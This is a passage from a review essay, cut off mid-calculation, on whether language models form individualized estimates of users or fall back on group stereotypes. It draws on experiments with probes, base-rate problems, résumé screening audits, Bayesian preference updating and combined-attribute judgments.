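A stated fact can also replace an estimate immediately. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a 2025 blog post, tests what happens when one person takes over a conversation from another. The test uses Llama 3.2 3B and covers only age. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 96 conversations in which the first two messages come from a user in one age group and the next three from a user in another. In half of them, the users announce the change. For example, a child who has been asking about dinosaurs goes to bed, and his mother asks for dinosaur activities suitable for a six-year-old.

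After an announcement, the probe's prediction almost always switched to the new age group immediately, so the mother's statement outweighed a topic typical of children. Without one, the switch took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age. When asked to name the user's age group, the model mostly answered "child", whoever the user was.

Here, as with Gemma and the man who designs clothes, the reading moved toward what the user had written most recently, though the two results look like opposites. That shift is correct when a mother replaces her son but wrong when a man starts talking about clothes. The post therefore can't show whether the model had recognized a new person or had given recent messages more weight. There were also only four conversations for each pair of age groups in each condition, and the probe was trained on conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote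 to suit each age.

Preferences are a harder case than age or gender, because users often reveal them without stating them. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models can infer a user's preferences from hints in long conversation histories. Average accuracy across models was 48.9% when the preference matched a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against a stereotype. *PersonaMem-v2* attributes the gap to models relying on what is typical of the population.

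The drop of 16 points is good evidence against purely individual modeling, but it doesn't establish stereotype lookup. A model that combines the stereotype with facts about the user would show the same drop if the hints were weak, since the group prior helps with typical users and hurts with atypical ones. Distinguishing the two explanations would require strengthening the hints and checking whether the gap closes. Individualized modeling also requires keeping track of whose preferences are whose, so it is more worrying that accuracy on the benchmark was 42.1% for the user's own preferences but only 17.5% when the model had to distinguish them from someone else's.

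### Questions with and without the deciding fact

Most research on third persons predates interest in user models. The best-known test is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Neplenbroek and colleagues took the character traits for their conversations from it. Each BBQ question is about two people from different groups and comes in two versions.

An *ambiguous* question leaves out the information needed to answer it. In a made-up example, a 24-year-old and a 78-year-old attend a computer class, and the model is asked who had trouble logging in. The options are the younger person, the older person and "can't be determined", and only the last is correct. A *disambiguated* question adds the deciding fact, for example that the 24-year-old forgot his password while the 78-year-old helped the rest of the class. The correct answer is now the younger person,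 and if the model still chooses the older one, the stereotype has overridden the fact.

In some disambiguated questions the fact agrees with the stereotype, and in others it contradicts it. The influence that the stereotype still has is therefore

$$\text{accuracy when the fact agrees} - \text{accuracy when the fact contradicts}.$$

A stereotyped answer to an ambiguous BBQ question shows that the model guesses from the group when it could have declined to guess, but not that it would ignore better information. Only the disambiguated version tests that, and the test is easy because the passage practically contains the answer. In terms of the estimation formula, BBQ covers cases with no personal evidence and cases with decisive evidence, but most of what people learn about one another falls in between.

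### Engineers, lawyers and professors

Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 engineer-lawyer problem falls in the middle of the scale. Participants learn that psychologists have described 100 engineers and lawyers, with 30 engineers in one version of the problem and 70 in the other. They then read one description, picked at random, and estimate the probability that the person is an engineer. The description says that Jack is 45, careful and ambitious, has no interest in politics, and enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

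Nobody can calculate the right answer without knowing how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers. Call that ratio $D$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds from the group sizes} \times D.$$

$D$ is the same whether the group contains 30 engineers or 70, so dividing the odds in the 70-engineer condition by the odds in the 30-engineer condition cancels it. The result should be $(70/30) \div (30/70) \approx 5.4$ for any description, and a value of 1 means the participant ignored the group sizes.

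Kahneman and Tversky found hardly any difference between the conditions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, includes the same problem and shows a moderate difference. The average estimate was 52% with 30 engineers and 68% with 70. The odds ratio is about 1.9, so people used the group sizes, but much less than they should have.

Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave six models a problem about 100 professors, of whom either 75 or 25 taught computer science and the rest taught humanities. The table shows how probable three of the models thought it was that a man called Jason was a computer scientist, first with 75 computer scientists and then with 25. The correct odds are 9 times as high in the first case as in the second.

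| Description of Jason | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits neither field in particular | 0.75, 0.25 (ratio 9) | 0.75, 0.25 (8.9) | 0.71, 0.27 (6.4) |
| Typical computer scientist | 0.78, 0.74 (1.3) | 0.76, 0.65 (1.7) | 0.89, 0.76 (2.6) |
| Typical humanities professor | 0.24, 0.24 (1.0) | 0.21, 0.17 (1.3) | 0.24, 0.20 (1.3) |

Four of the six models used the group sizes almost perfectly when the description was uninformative, and did far better than people. But all six nearly ignored the group sizes when the description fitted a stereotype.

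The models used a stereotype about the profession in place of the group sizes, which is closer to lookup than to individualized modeling. Although the description is personal information about Jason, it influences the estimate only because it resembles a typical computer scientist.

Li and Rui's last experiment supports this interpretation. They described a student called Adam who resembled a typical student of agriculture or veterinary science, the least common of three fields, and did not say how many students were in each field. The models judged that field the most probable for Adam. When asked separately how well the description distinguished students in that field from others, the models gave answers implying that it barely did. Their probabilities for Adam closely followed their ratings of how similar he was to a student in each field, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98.

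However, the wording of the request matters a great deal. In the experiment with Jason, changing "indicate" the probability to "compute" it was enough to make a model work through Bayes' rule. This may explain why Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They put sixteen classic psychology questions to twelve models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten that concerned beliefs, including one on base rates. Their prompts asked the model to explain its answer and to state whether it had relied on intuition or calculation, which could easily have encouraged it to calculate. The original questions are also famous, so the correct answers may have been in the models' training data. These are all older models, and newer ones that reason at length before answering may well calculate without a reminder.

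### A fact that settles the question

The doctor and nurse problem that Cao and colleagues gave to people uses a much more diagnostic fact, that one of the two had performed surgery. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, ran the problem on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 420 sessions for each. Before learning this fact or anything else about either person, GPT-4o typically gave a 73% chance that the man was the doctor and the woman the nurse, and Claude gave 67%.

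Learning that the person had performed surgery almost eliminated the influence of gender. In the sessions where Claude had first estimated how often doctors and nurses operate, all 210 of its answers gave a 100% probability that the person was a doctor, whether the surgery was performed by the man or the woman. People in the original study still thought the man somewhat more likely to be the doctor. The models relied on gender less than people did because they treated surgery as proof that the person was a doctor. In at least 99% of sessions, they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, and under Bayes' rule that estimate makes the probability 100% for either gender.

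People had allowed that some nurses perform surgery. The models' confidence therefore came from a rule about the job, and the result doesn't show that they can weigh a less decisive fact against gender. The order of the questions also mattered. When Claude answered who was the doctor before estimating how often doctors and nurses operate, its typical answer was 95%.

After giving the same models a similar problem about pilots, Vitali and Banaji asked them to rate a stranger who thought that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4o typically gave the stranger a 2 for fairness and Claude always gave a 1, although both had just relied on gender to estimate who was the pilot. A model's disapproval of stereotypes is therefore not evidence that its own estimates are free of them.

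### Names and qualifications on a résumé

Researchers can vary the qualifications on a résumé in small steps. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, started from 186 real job descriptions. For each job, they had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They made a weaker version by removing some of these and a stronger one by adding qualifications that the employer preferred. A good screener should choose the better résumé in every pair with unequal qualifications. They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different wording, where a good screener should decline to choose. In these pairs, names or awards signalled that the applicant was a Black or White man or woman.

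When one applicant was better qualified, Claude Sonnet 4 picked that applicant 96% of the time, while many of the nine models scored 95% or lower. The models were less reliable when the applicants were equally qualified. They often chose one when they should have declined to choose, and they chose applicants from different groups at different rates. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models favoured Black applicants and women.

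The applicant's group thus affected the decision when the qualifications didn't favor either choice, as the combined estimate predicts it would most strongly. But the direction of the effect doesn't fit a stereotype about software engineers. Castleman and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained the models to avoid bias. If so, the models detect the applicant's group and respond to it without applying what is typical of the group. None of the three positions covers this possibility.

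Other audits have reached different conclusions about how much names matter. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used 210 résumés for 14 jobs, changing the names while keeping the qualifications fixed. They found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or caste in any of four models, but they cite a large earlier experiment in which women's names raised scores and Black men's names lowered them. Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers asked for a judgment. In Roy and colleagues' tests, numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did, and when models compared two résumés, their order affected the choice. Pass-or-fail decisions could also hide a small effect of a name, since most small changes don't move a candidate from fail to pass or the reverse.

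The choice of baseline matters too. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same résumés with and without a name. One version of Claude scored a well-qualified human resources applicant higher with a name than without one, for names suggesting Black, Hispanic and White men and women. A stereotype about one group can't explain an increase for all of them. The model may have given the named résumés higher scores because they were complete.

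Language models can infer a person's group from a résumé even when the name is removed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 neutral résumés from a Singapore setting and made 4,000 variants without names. The variants differed in languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. Eighteen models identified the intended group with high accuracy, and their choices favoured the details associated with Chinese and White men. Asking for an explanation sometimes made the bias worse, which counts against the hope that more deliberation would correct stereotyping in models as it can in humans. *Beyond the Name* (2026) kept languages identical across 620 résumés and still reports a recovery rate of 0.757 for ethnic and cultural background from the remaining prose.

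These results complicate the distinction between group evidence and individuating information. Volunteering at a temple, for example, is a fact about one applicant that also suggests which group the applicant belongs to. Such a fact enters the combined estimate twice, as information about the person and as a group cue that can strengthen a stereotype. If an experimenter adds personal details to a profile and the stereotype persists, the details themselves may have cued it. A cleaner test would use details that are equally common in every group, such as a particular exam result.

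### Which facts win, and what remains inside the model

A fact about a person seems to override a stereotype most reliably when the text states it outright and it settles the question by itself, as performing surgery did for models that treated it as something only doctors do. Listed qualifications are nearly as reliable when one applicant has strictly more of them. A preference that the user only hints at is much less effective, especially if it is unusual for their group. A vivid description can override a statistic, but often by introducing a stereotype of its own. This pattern suggests that models combine stereotypes with facts about the person rather than relying on only one of them, though they weigh the evidence badly. They treat some inconclusive facts as proof, and they underuse group sizes that they could apply correctly if prompted to calculate.

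For gender, a user's own statement should settle the question. Llama's direct answers followed it for nearly all women and most men. None of its answers to non-binary users counted as correct, probably because it tended to explain the term by mentioning men and women. The contrast between answer and probe was sharpest for women. Llama's probe classified 39% of the women who talked about men's topics as men, while Llama answered correctly for 98% of those women. This resembles the difference between activating a stereotype and applying it, but a simpler explanation is that Llama can find the words "I'm a woman" in the introduction, which is still in its input, and answer without using any estimate of the user it has formed. The correct answer and the incorrect classification might come from two separate processes, neither of which has corrected the other.

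Whether the trace matters depends on how it affects answers that the introduction doesn't supply. Llama's indirect answers referred to these women as men 6.1% of the time, about three percentage points more than after neutral topics, so little of the internal shift reached the explicit wording. The shift could still have subtler effects, since a recommendation can change without mentioning gender, and Yan and colleagues found that larger internal shifts went with larger changes in film recommendations. But those recommendations may follow the topics, as with the user who mentions Kwanzaa, rather than a mistaken inference about the user.

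To show that a stereotype survives inside the model and still affects the user, researchers would need to remove the model's internal representation of the wrong group, leave the topics in place, and check whether the recommendations change. The same test would be useful for résumés, because Castleman and colleagues measured only the models' choices. A model that picks the better applicant might still encode the stereotype and apply it when two applicants are closely matched.

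## Whether the estimate changes correctly as a conversation goes on

A user who says "I'm a man" settles the question of his gender, but most of the evidence people give about themselves is weaker and comes out gradually. A model that treats the user as an individual has to adjust its estimate with each new piece of evidence.

### What correct updating requires

Suppose an assistant wants to know whether a traveller cares mainly about price. With made-up numbers, price-minded travellers choose the cheapest flight 80% of the time, and other travellers choose it 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this traveller is price-minded should double ($0.8/0.4$) each time they choose the cheapest flight and fall to a third ($0.2/0.6$) each time they don't. In general, for two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ about the user and a new observation $x_t$,

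$$\log\frac{P(h_1\mid x_{1:t})}{P(h_2\mid x_{1:t})} - \log\frac{P(h_1\mid x_{1:t-1})}{P(h_2\mid x_{1:t-1})} = \log\frac{P(x_t\mid h_1)}{P(x_t\mid h_2)}.$$

The right-hand side determines the direction and size of each update, and the weighting formula for the combined estimate is a special case of this equation. The assistant also has to retain earlier updates. If the traveller starts at even odds, chooses the cheapest flight three times and then chooses a more expensive one, the probability that they are price-minded should end at 73%. It would end at 62% if every update were half the right size on the log scale, and at 25% if the assistant used only the latest choice. An assistant at 62% might recommend the same flight as one at 73%, so a test that checks only the final recommendation can miss an error in the size of the updates.

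The order of the choices doesn't matter as long as the traveller's preferences stay the same. If preferences can change, older evidence should count for less, and an assistant that gives it full weight will misjudge the traveller's current preferences.

### Learning what a traveller wants

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how language models update, using simulated travellers whose preferences stay fixed and hidden. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. A traveller can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each feature, or no preference, which gives 624 possible travellers. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and the traveller reveals which one they wanted. After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100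 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

The standard was an ideal Bayesian assistant. It starts with equal probability on all 624 possible travellers and, after each choice, rules out those who would have chosen differently. It then recommends the flight that is best on average for those who remain. The table shows how often each assistant recommended the right flight. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

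| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the ideal assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |

Llama 3 70B learned a fair amount, but most of the eight untrained models hardly improved after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did extending the conversation to 30 rounds. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and none belongs to the newer generation trained to reason at length.

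The researchers then trained three of the smaller models on sample conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, it made the ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in early rounds. All three models learned more from the ideal assistant's guesses than from the correct answers. This makes sense because the ideal assistant's guesses always follow from the traveller's choices so far, while a model trained on the correct answers has to produce a first-round answer that nobody could work out.

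Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as travellers. The untrained models predicted these people's choices well after one round but did not improve after that. The researchers attribute the good start to people's predictable preferences, such as wanting cheaper flights. A model relying only on a group prior for travellers in general would show the same pattern, so a high score with real users is not evidence that a model has learned anything about them as individuals. The trained models did improve over the rounds, although people's inconsistent choices limited how accurate any assistant could be.

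### Wrong beliefs and unused beliefs

A bad recommendation can come from a wrong estimate of the traveller or from a failure to use a good one. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, separated these causes in Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. They trained linear probes to recover, from the model's activations, the probabilities it assigned to the traveller's possible preferences. In both trained versions, the probabilities recovered from the middle layers resembled the ideal assistant's, more closely in the version that had learned from the ideal assistant. There was no such resemblance in the untrained model.

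The researchers next calculated which flight each model should have recommended given its decoded beliefs, and compared it with the flight the model did recommend. The table shows how often each matched the ideal assistant.

| Gemma 2 9B trained on | Its own recommendations | Recommendations calculated from its decoded beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The ideal assistant's guesses | 84% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 69% | 78% |

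The first model used its beliefs about as well as possible, so most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves. The second had worse beliefs and also did not use some of the information it encoded.

An intervention by Tsvilodub and colleagues supports this diagnosis. They blended in activations typical of a particular preference, such as a strong liking for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The model trained on the ideal assistant's guesses responded correctly 77% of the time and the model trained on correct answers 52%, where chance is 50%. The edit had to cover eight layers and dozens of tokens, because changing a single position had no effect. The estimate of the user seems to be spread across layers and tokens, so a narrow probe or edit could easily miss it.

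### From ratings to types

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) measured how seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters updated their estimates after every turn. In the simplest task, the model sees up to 100 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next one. The researchers took the probability it gave to the answer "heads" as its estimate. The small models stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 100%. This overshoot may partly come from the measure, because a model that always names the likelier side can be confident in its answer without being wrong about the coin's bias.

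For another task, Samanta and colleagues derived four types of film viewer from real ratings and described each type to the model by its average rating for every film. The model then saw 50 ratings from a new user, one at a time, and had to identify the user's type and predict how that user would rate another film. Titles and genres were hidden, so the model could use only the pattern of ratings. The table shows the distance between the models' probabilities and the Bayesian ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100.

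| Model | User's type | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

The larger models identified the viewer's type better, but their predicted ratings were further from the Bayesian ones. Some gap was inevitable because the Bayesian calculation used how much viewers of each type varied, while the models were given only averages, but this doesn't explain why the gap tended to grow with model size. Some models predicted ratings better when the researchers told them which type they had judged most likely, which suggests that they had not been making full use of their own inference.

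The same gap appeared in medical triage. The strongest models gave about 80% probability to a simulated patient's true communication style, such as exaggerating or playing down symptoms, but did not reliably correct for it when judging urgency. In another task, models read about a social conflict and estimated whether the person describing it was in the wrong. They were more lenient when talking to that person than when observing the same facts, though the larger models became less lenient as evidence accumulated. Models may therefore update their estimates of a user in biased ways that tests on third persons would miss.

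### Whether a type counts as an individual

In the film task, the correct prediction averages what the four types would give, weighted by how likely the user is to belong to each. This is the lookup equation with four taste groups in place of demographic ones. The simulated users differ only by type, so a perfect score would show excellent updating but would not be evidence of individualized modeling.

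Although one could write the flight task the same way, as a sum over 624 types, the ideal assistant starts by treating every combination of preferences as equally likely. Learning that a traveller wants cheap flights therefore implies nothing about whether they mind stops. In Brewer's terms, a preference in this task is an attribute of the person, not a category. This makes the trained models' success better evidence for individualized modeling, though preferences about four features of a flight describe very little of a person.

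An experimenter could adapt the film task to test whether a model tracks the individual user or only infers a type. The new version would include a user who rates nearly everything like type 2 but consistently loves one kind of film that type 2 dislikes. A model that only infers types would keep predicting low ratings for those films, while a model that tracks the individual would learn to predict high ones.

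### Longer interactions

A model that updates its estimate well at first may do so less accurately later. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games that hide something about the other players, such as their strategy or cards. The researchers decoded the models' beliefs with linear probes after each round and correlated the updates with those that Bayes' rule requires. The correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in a simple repeated game, and by turn 3 in both a version of poker and a game about finding an impostor.

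The size of Llama's updates also changed over the repeated game, from about right early on to too small later. The opponents' first and latest moves were the easiest to decode from Llama's activations, and those in the middle were the hardest. If the same holds for users, what someone mentions halfway through a conversation would have the least influence on the model's estimate of them.

These findings may well not apply to users, because the model plays against an opponent and reads about them in a list of past moves, which is closer to judging a third person than to serving a user. Probes may also become less reliable at measuring small changes once a belief is close to certain, which would make updating appear to decline. The models' failure to use their beliefs is harder to explain away, because choosing the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own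 play in about 95% of the repeated games.

### When the user's preferences change

Real users change their minds, so retaining old evidence can be a mistake. An earlier benchmark, *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), includes questions about a user's latest preference. It reports an average score of 43% across four models with histories of a million tokens, where chance is 25%. A low score on the latest-preference questions could mean that the model forgot the preference or never registered the change.

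Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *HorizonBench*. In their example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct frameworks, but she never announces the change. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model has to choose among five replies, one of which suits her old preference. The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation.

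All 25 models in the main comparison did worse when the preference had changed, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Their wrong answers matched the old preference 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were evenly spread. Both effects are consistent but small. The models also did poorly on unchanged preferences, partly because the researchers had kept only questions that five models failed without the history.

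In a smaller but more informative experiment on 200 questions, Li and colleagues kept only the conversations relevant to the preference. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history, so finding the relevant passages was not the main difficulty. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. These models can evidently use a change that the user states, but they often fail to infer one that the user doesn't.

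It is debatable whether models should always infer a new preference from a life event. Concluding that a new chief executive wants direct answers requires a generalization about chief executives, so the benchmark partly rewards applying a stereotype. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked about preferences that a planned new experience might affect. Only 17.5% of these experiences were followed by large shifts in two or more of the six preferences. Becoming a chief executive presumably matters more than the typical planned experience, but an event should often lower a model's confidence in the old preference without replacing it. This only partly excuses the models' errors, because in most of the histories the researchers checked, the simulated users expressed the new preference more often than the old one, and the models' accuracy didn't reliably improve in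 those cases.

When it is unclear whether a preference still holds, a model can ask the user. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, using preferences that were established, uncertain or revised. A user might say she likes savoury food, then mention exploring bakeries, and later say she has come to enjoy something sweet. Human annotators chose the reply that acted directly on the old preference 90% of the time when it was established, but only 9% of the time when it was uncertain and 6% when the user had revised it. In the uncertain and revised cases, they mostly preferred a reply that asked, checked, offered options or adjusted.

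Dey and colleagues compared eight models' choices among four ready-made replies, two of them acceptable, with the replies the models wrote themselves.

| State of the preference | Chose an acceptable reply | Wrote an acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 82% | 37% |
| Revised | 84% | 48% |

Guessing would get half of the choices right, so the first column overstates how well the models recognize acceptable replies. A model would score 82% if it recognized an acceptable reply about 65% of the time and guessed otherwise, and 65% is still well above 37%. When the models wrote their own replies, they usually acted on the old preference, even after the user had revised it.

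### A missing ability or an unused one

Training improved updating in the flight task, either by creating an ability or by bringing out one that was already there. Untrained Gemma probably lacked the ability to build up an estimate of the traveller, because the relevant information could not be decoded from the model and a good prompt did not bring the ability out. However, a linear probe can't rule out that the model encoded an estimate in some other form. Training on flights evidently taught Gemma something more general than facts about flights, since its accuracy also rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at recommending products in a web shop.

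Dey and colleagues' results look more like models failing to use an ability they have. In four open-weight models, linear probes could tell with 80.5% accuracy (chance is 33%) whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised. The models also wrote the right kind of reply 95% of the time when told which kind to write. Yet removing or amplifying the decoded information had no significant effect on the kind of reply they chose, and neither instructions nor examples reliably fixed the problem. Training that rewarded the models for preparing the kind of reply people prefer in each situation raised the share of acceptable replies from 48% to 65.5%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary training on reply quality.

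Small models seem unable to accumulate indirect evidence until they are trained to, whereas many models encode the state of a preference but don't act on it. In both cases, success after training shows that the architecture allows correct updating, but not that the chatbots people use today update correctly about their users.

Developers can also track the user outside the model, as the cold-start systems do. *LikeBench* (2025) reports that writing a running profile of the user after every turn slightly improved the two best models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but not the others. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5 maintain five competing hypotheses about what a user wants and reweights them after each choice the user makes. In the developers' own tests on data from 50 real people, the system correctly predicted which reply a person would prefer 61% of the time after 20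 turns, compared with 54% for the best alternative, a running summary.

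## Whether attributes are combined or merely added

Most users reveal several things about themselves. A model could encode each of them correctly and still treat them separately. It would then represent a carpenter with a Harvard degree as having the typical traits of carpenters plus those of Harvard graduates. A person who learned both facts would probably wonder how a Harvard graduate became a carpenter.

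### The additivity test

Researchers can test whether a model does more than add the effects of two attributes by varying them independently and comparing the four estimates. In a made-up example, a model rates from 0 to 10 how much a user cares about status.

| | No degree | Harvard degree |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 5 | 7 |
| Carpenter | 4 | 3 |

If each attribute contributes a fixed amount, the estimate is a baseline plus one term per attribute. With the office worker without a degree as the baseline, the Harvard degree adds 2 and carpentry subtracts 1, so the Harvard-educated carpenter should get $5 + 2 - 1 = 6$. The model gives 3. The difference is the *interaction*:

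$$E_{11} - E_{10} - E_{01} + E_{00} = 3 - 7 - 4 + 5 = -3,$$

where the first subscript is 1 if the user has the degree and the second is 1 if the user is a carpenter.

All four prompts should state both attributes. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), which concerns simulated users, warns that changing one attribute can also change choices tied to an unstated attribute. If a prompt mentioned only the Harvard degree, the model might assume an office job, and the apparent effect of the degree would include the effect of the assumed job.

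Additivity fits stereotype lookup because a model that looks up each group separately gets the same contribution from "Harvard graduate" whatever else is true of the user. Under individualized modeling, the meaning of one fact can depend on another. But an additive result doesn't prove lookup, because under Bayes' rule the log-odds from independent pieces of evidence should add up. The test can therefore distinguish lookup from individualized modeling only where the right answer differs from the sum.

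Whether two attributes interact can also depend on the scale used. Suppose two independent facts each quadruple the odds that a user is a parent, starting from 50%. Either fact alone raises the probability to 80%, and both together raise it to 94%. Adding the two 30-point increases to 50% would give an impossible 110%, so there is an interaction of −16 points in the probabilities but none in the log-odds. The interaction in the table would remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the estimates, because the degree raises the estimate for the office worker and lowers it for the carpenter.

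A stored stereotype can produce even a reversal if it is about the combination of attributes. *Judging Compound Social Categories* (Groom, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) describes early work in which Brewer proposed that people have separate images of the senior citizen, the grandmotherly type and the elder statesman. A model that had learned the same images from text would show an interaction between age and gender without reasoning about any individual. The lookup equation allows for this if its groups include combinations such as "old man".

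Rare combinations of attributes give the best evidence of whether a model is recalling a stereotype. Training text contains many generalizations about old men but very few about Harvard-educated carpenters, so a model that infers something distinctive about the carpenters has probably worked it out from the combination.

### How people judge surprising combinations

In 1990, Kunda, Miller and Claire asked people to describe members of combined social groups, such as Harvard-educated carpenters. Hampton (1996) reports in *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts* that participants made up stories to explain the carpenter: he might have dropped out of college, become disillusioned with business, or wanted to build furniture of very high quality. They also credited blind marathon runners with great courage. Attributes like these, which people ascribe to the combination but to neither group alone,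 are called *emergent attributes*. Participants' ratings of a combination could not be fully predicted from their ratings of its two parts. More surprising combinations also prompted more causal reasoning, with Harvard-educated carpenters prompting more than Harvard-educated lawyers.

A second study from 1990, by Hastie, Schroeder and Weber, measured how often the effect occurred. Participants rated people on 15 scales, such as warm to cold. The rating for a combination was at least one step outside the range set by its two parts in 23% of cases for congruent pairs, such as a feminist social worker, and 33% for incongruent pairs, such as a Republican social worker.

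The first figure is weak evidence against adding. If feminists and social workers both seem warmer than average, a simple sum makes the feminist social worker warmer than either. But when one group is rated above average and the other below, the sum always lies between them, so a rating outside that range needs another explanation. This is presumably more common with incongruent pairs, which makes the 33% stronger evidence, though some of those ratings could be noise.

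Emergent attributes are much rarer in other domains. Hampton, who counted them more strictly, found only 3 among 174 attributes of combined everyday categories. A study of personality traits found none, even for contradictory pairs such as "thorough and haphazard".

Hampton also distinguishes two sources of emergent attributes. Some come from knowledge of real examples, as when people say that pet birds talk because they know of parrots. They couldn't have inferred this from what they know about pets or birds in general. Only the second kind involves reasoning about the combination, as when people imagine keeping a pet snake, realize that venom would be a problem, and say that the snake has no venom gland.

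People can also judge a combination of attributes by generalizing from one person they remember, which doesn't require a stereotype or much reasoning. Groom and colleagues had students rate either male or female elementary schoolteachers in general, then a particular one they remembered. On a ten-point scale, the two ratings differed by an average of 1.11 for male teachers and 1.82 for female teachers. When asked, 80% of those who rated male teachers said they had been thinking of the same person both times, compared with 16% of those who rated female teachers. People seem to have a general image of female teachers, the more familiar combination, and to generalize from an individual when they rate male teachers.

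A language model could do the same with a rare combination if its training text contained one well-known example. That text may also include Kunda, Miller and Claire's carpenter example, so a good test would use new combinations.

The stories about the Harvard-educated carpenter still describe a type of person. Participants knew only two facts about him and would presumably have told the same stories about any other carpenter with a Harvard education. This reasoning goes beyond looking up a stereotype, but only more information about the man could show which story is true.

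### Opinions that don't fit the group

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested how models simulate people with unusual combinations of traits. They call a persona *incongruous* if one of its traits makes another less likely, as with a political liberal who supports more military spending. Such people are common. In the survey used in the paper, 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

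The researchers combined 60 opinions with six group labels: liberal, conservative, Black, White, male and female. Seven models, six of them based on Llama 2, wrote statements that a person with the given label and opinion would agree with. GPT-4 then judged which side of the issue each statement supported. The table shows how often that side matched the assigned opinion.

| Topic | Opinion only | Opinion fits the group | Opinion doesn't fit the group |
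|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The prompt stated the opinion, but the models sometimes wrote what was typical of the group instead. GPT-3.5, the most reliable of the seven models, scored at least 98% on race and gender even when the opinion was atypical of the group. On politics, its score fell from 100% when the opinion was typical to 83.5% when it wasn't. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

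Liu and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralize from the group label. That is a reasonable explanation, but simply adding the effects of the label and the opinion would produce much the same drop, since the two pull the statement in opposite directions. But if the effects simply added, a fitting label should also help, and for gender it didn't, even though there was plenty of room for improvement. The experiment can't settle the matter because the models never wrote for a group without an assigned opinion, so one of the four combinations of label and opinion is missing.

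It also scored only which side a statement took. A model would succeed whether it reasoned about the combination, for example by having the liberal argue that a stronger army protects democratic allies, or just repeated a conservative slogan. Statements for incongruous personas exaggerated the group's features less than those for congruous ones, but they were also slightly less varied, so there is no sign that the unusual combinations led to richer portraits. The difficulty with mixed opinions fits the finding that simulated people's attitudes correlate too strongly.

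### Race and gender on résumés

Résumé studies more often fill all four cells. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had models score résumés and varied the applicant's apparent race and gender. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a later summary by the researchers, gives results for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Compared with equally qualified White men, White women scored 0.223 points higher, Black men about 0.30 lower and Black women 0.379 higher. Adding the separate effects of race and gender predicts a score for Black women of

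$$0.223 - 0.30 \approx -0.08,$$

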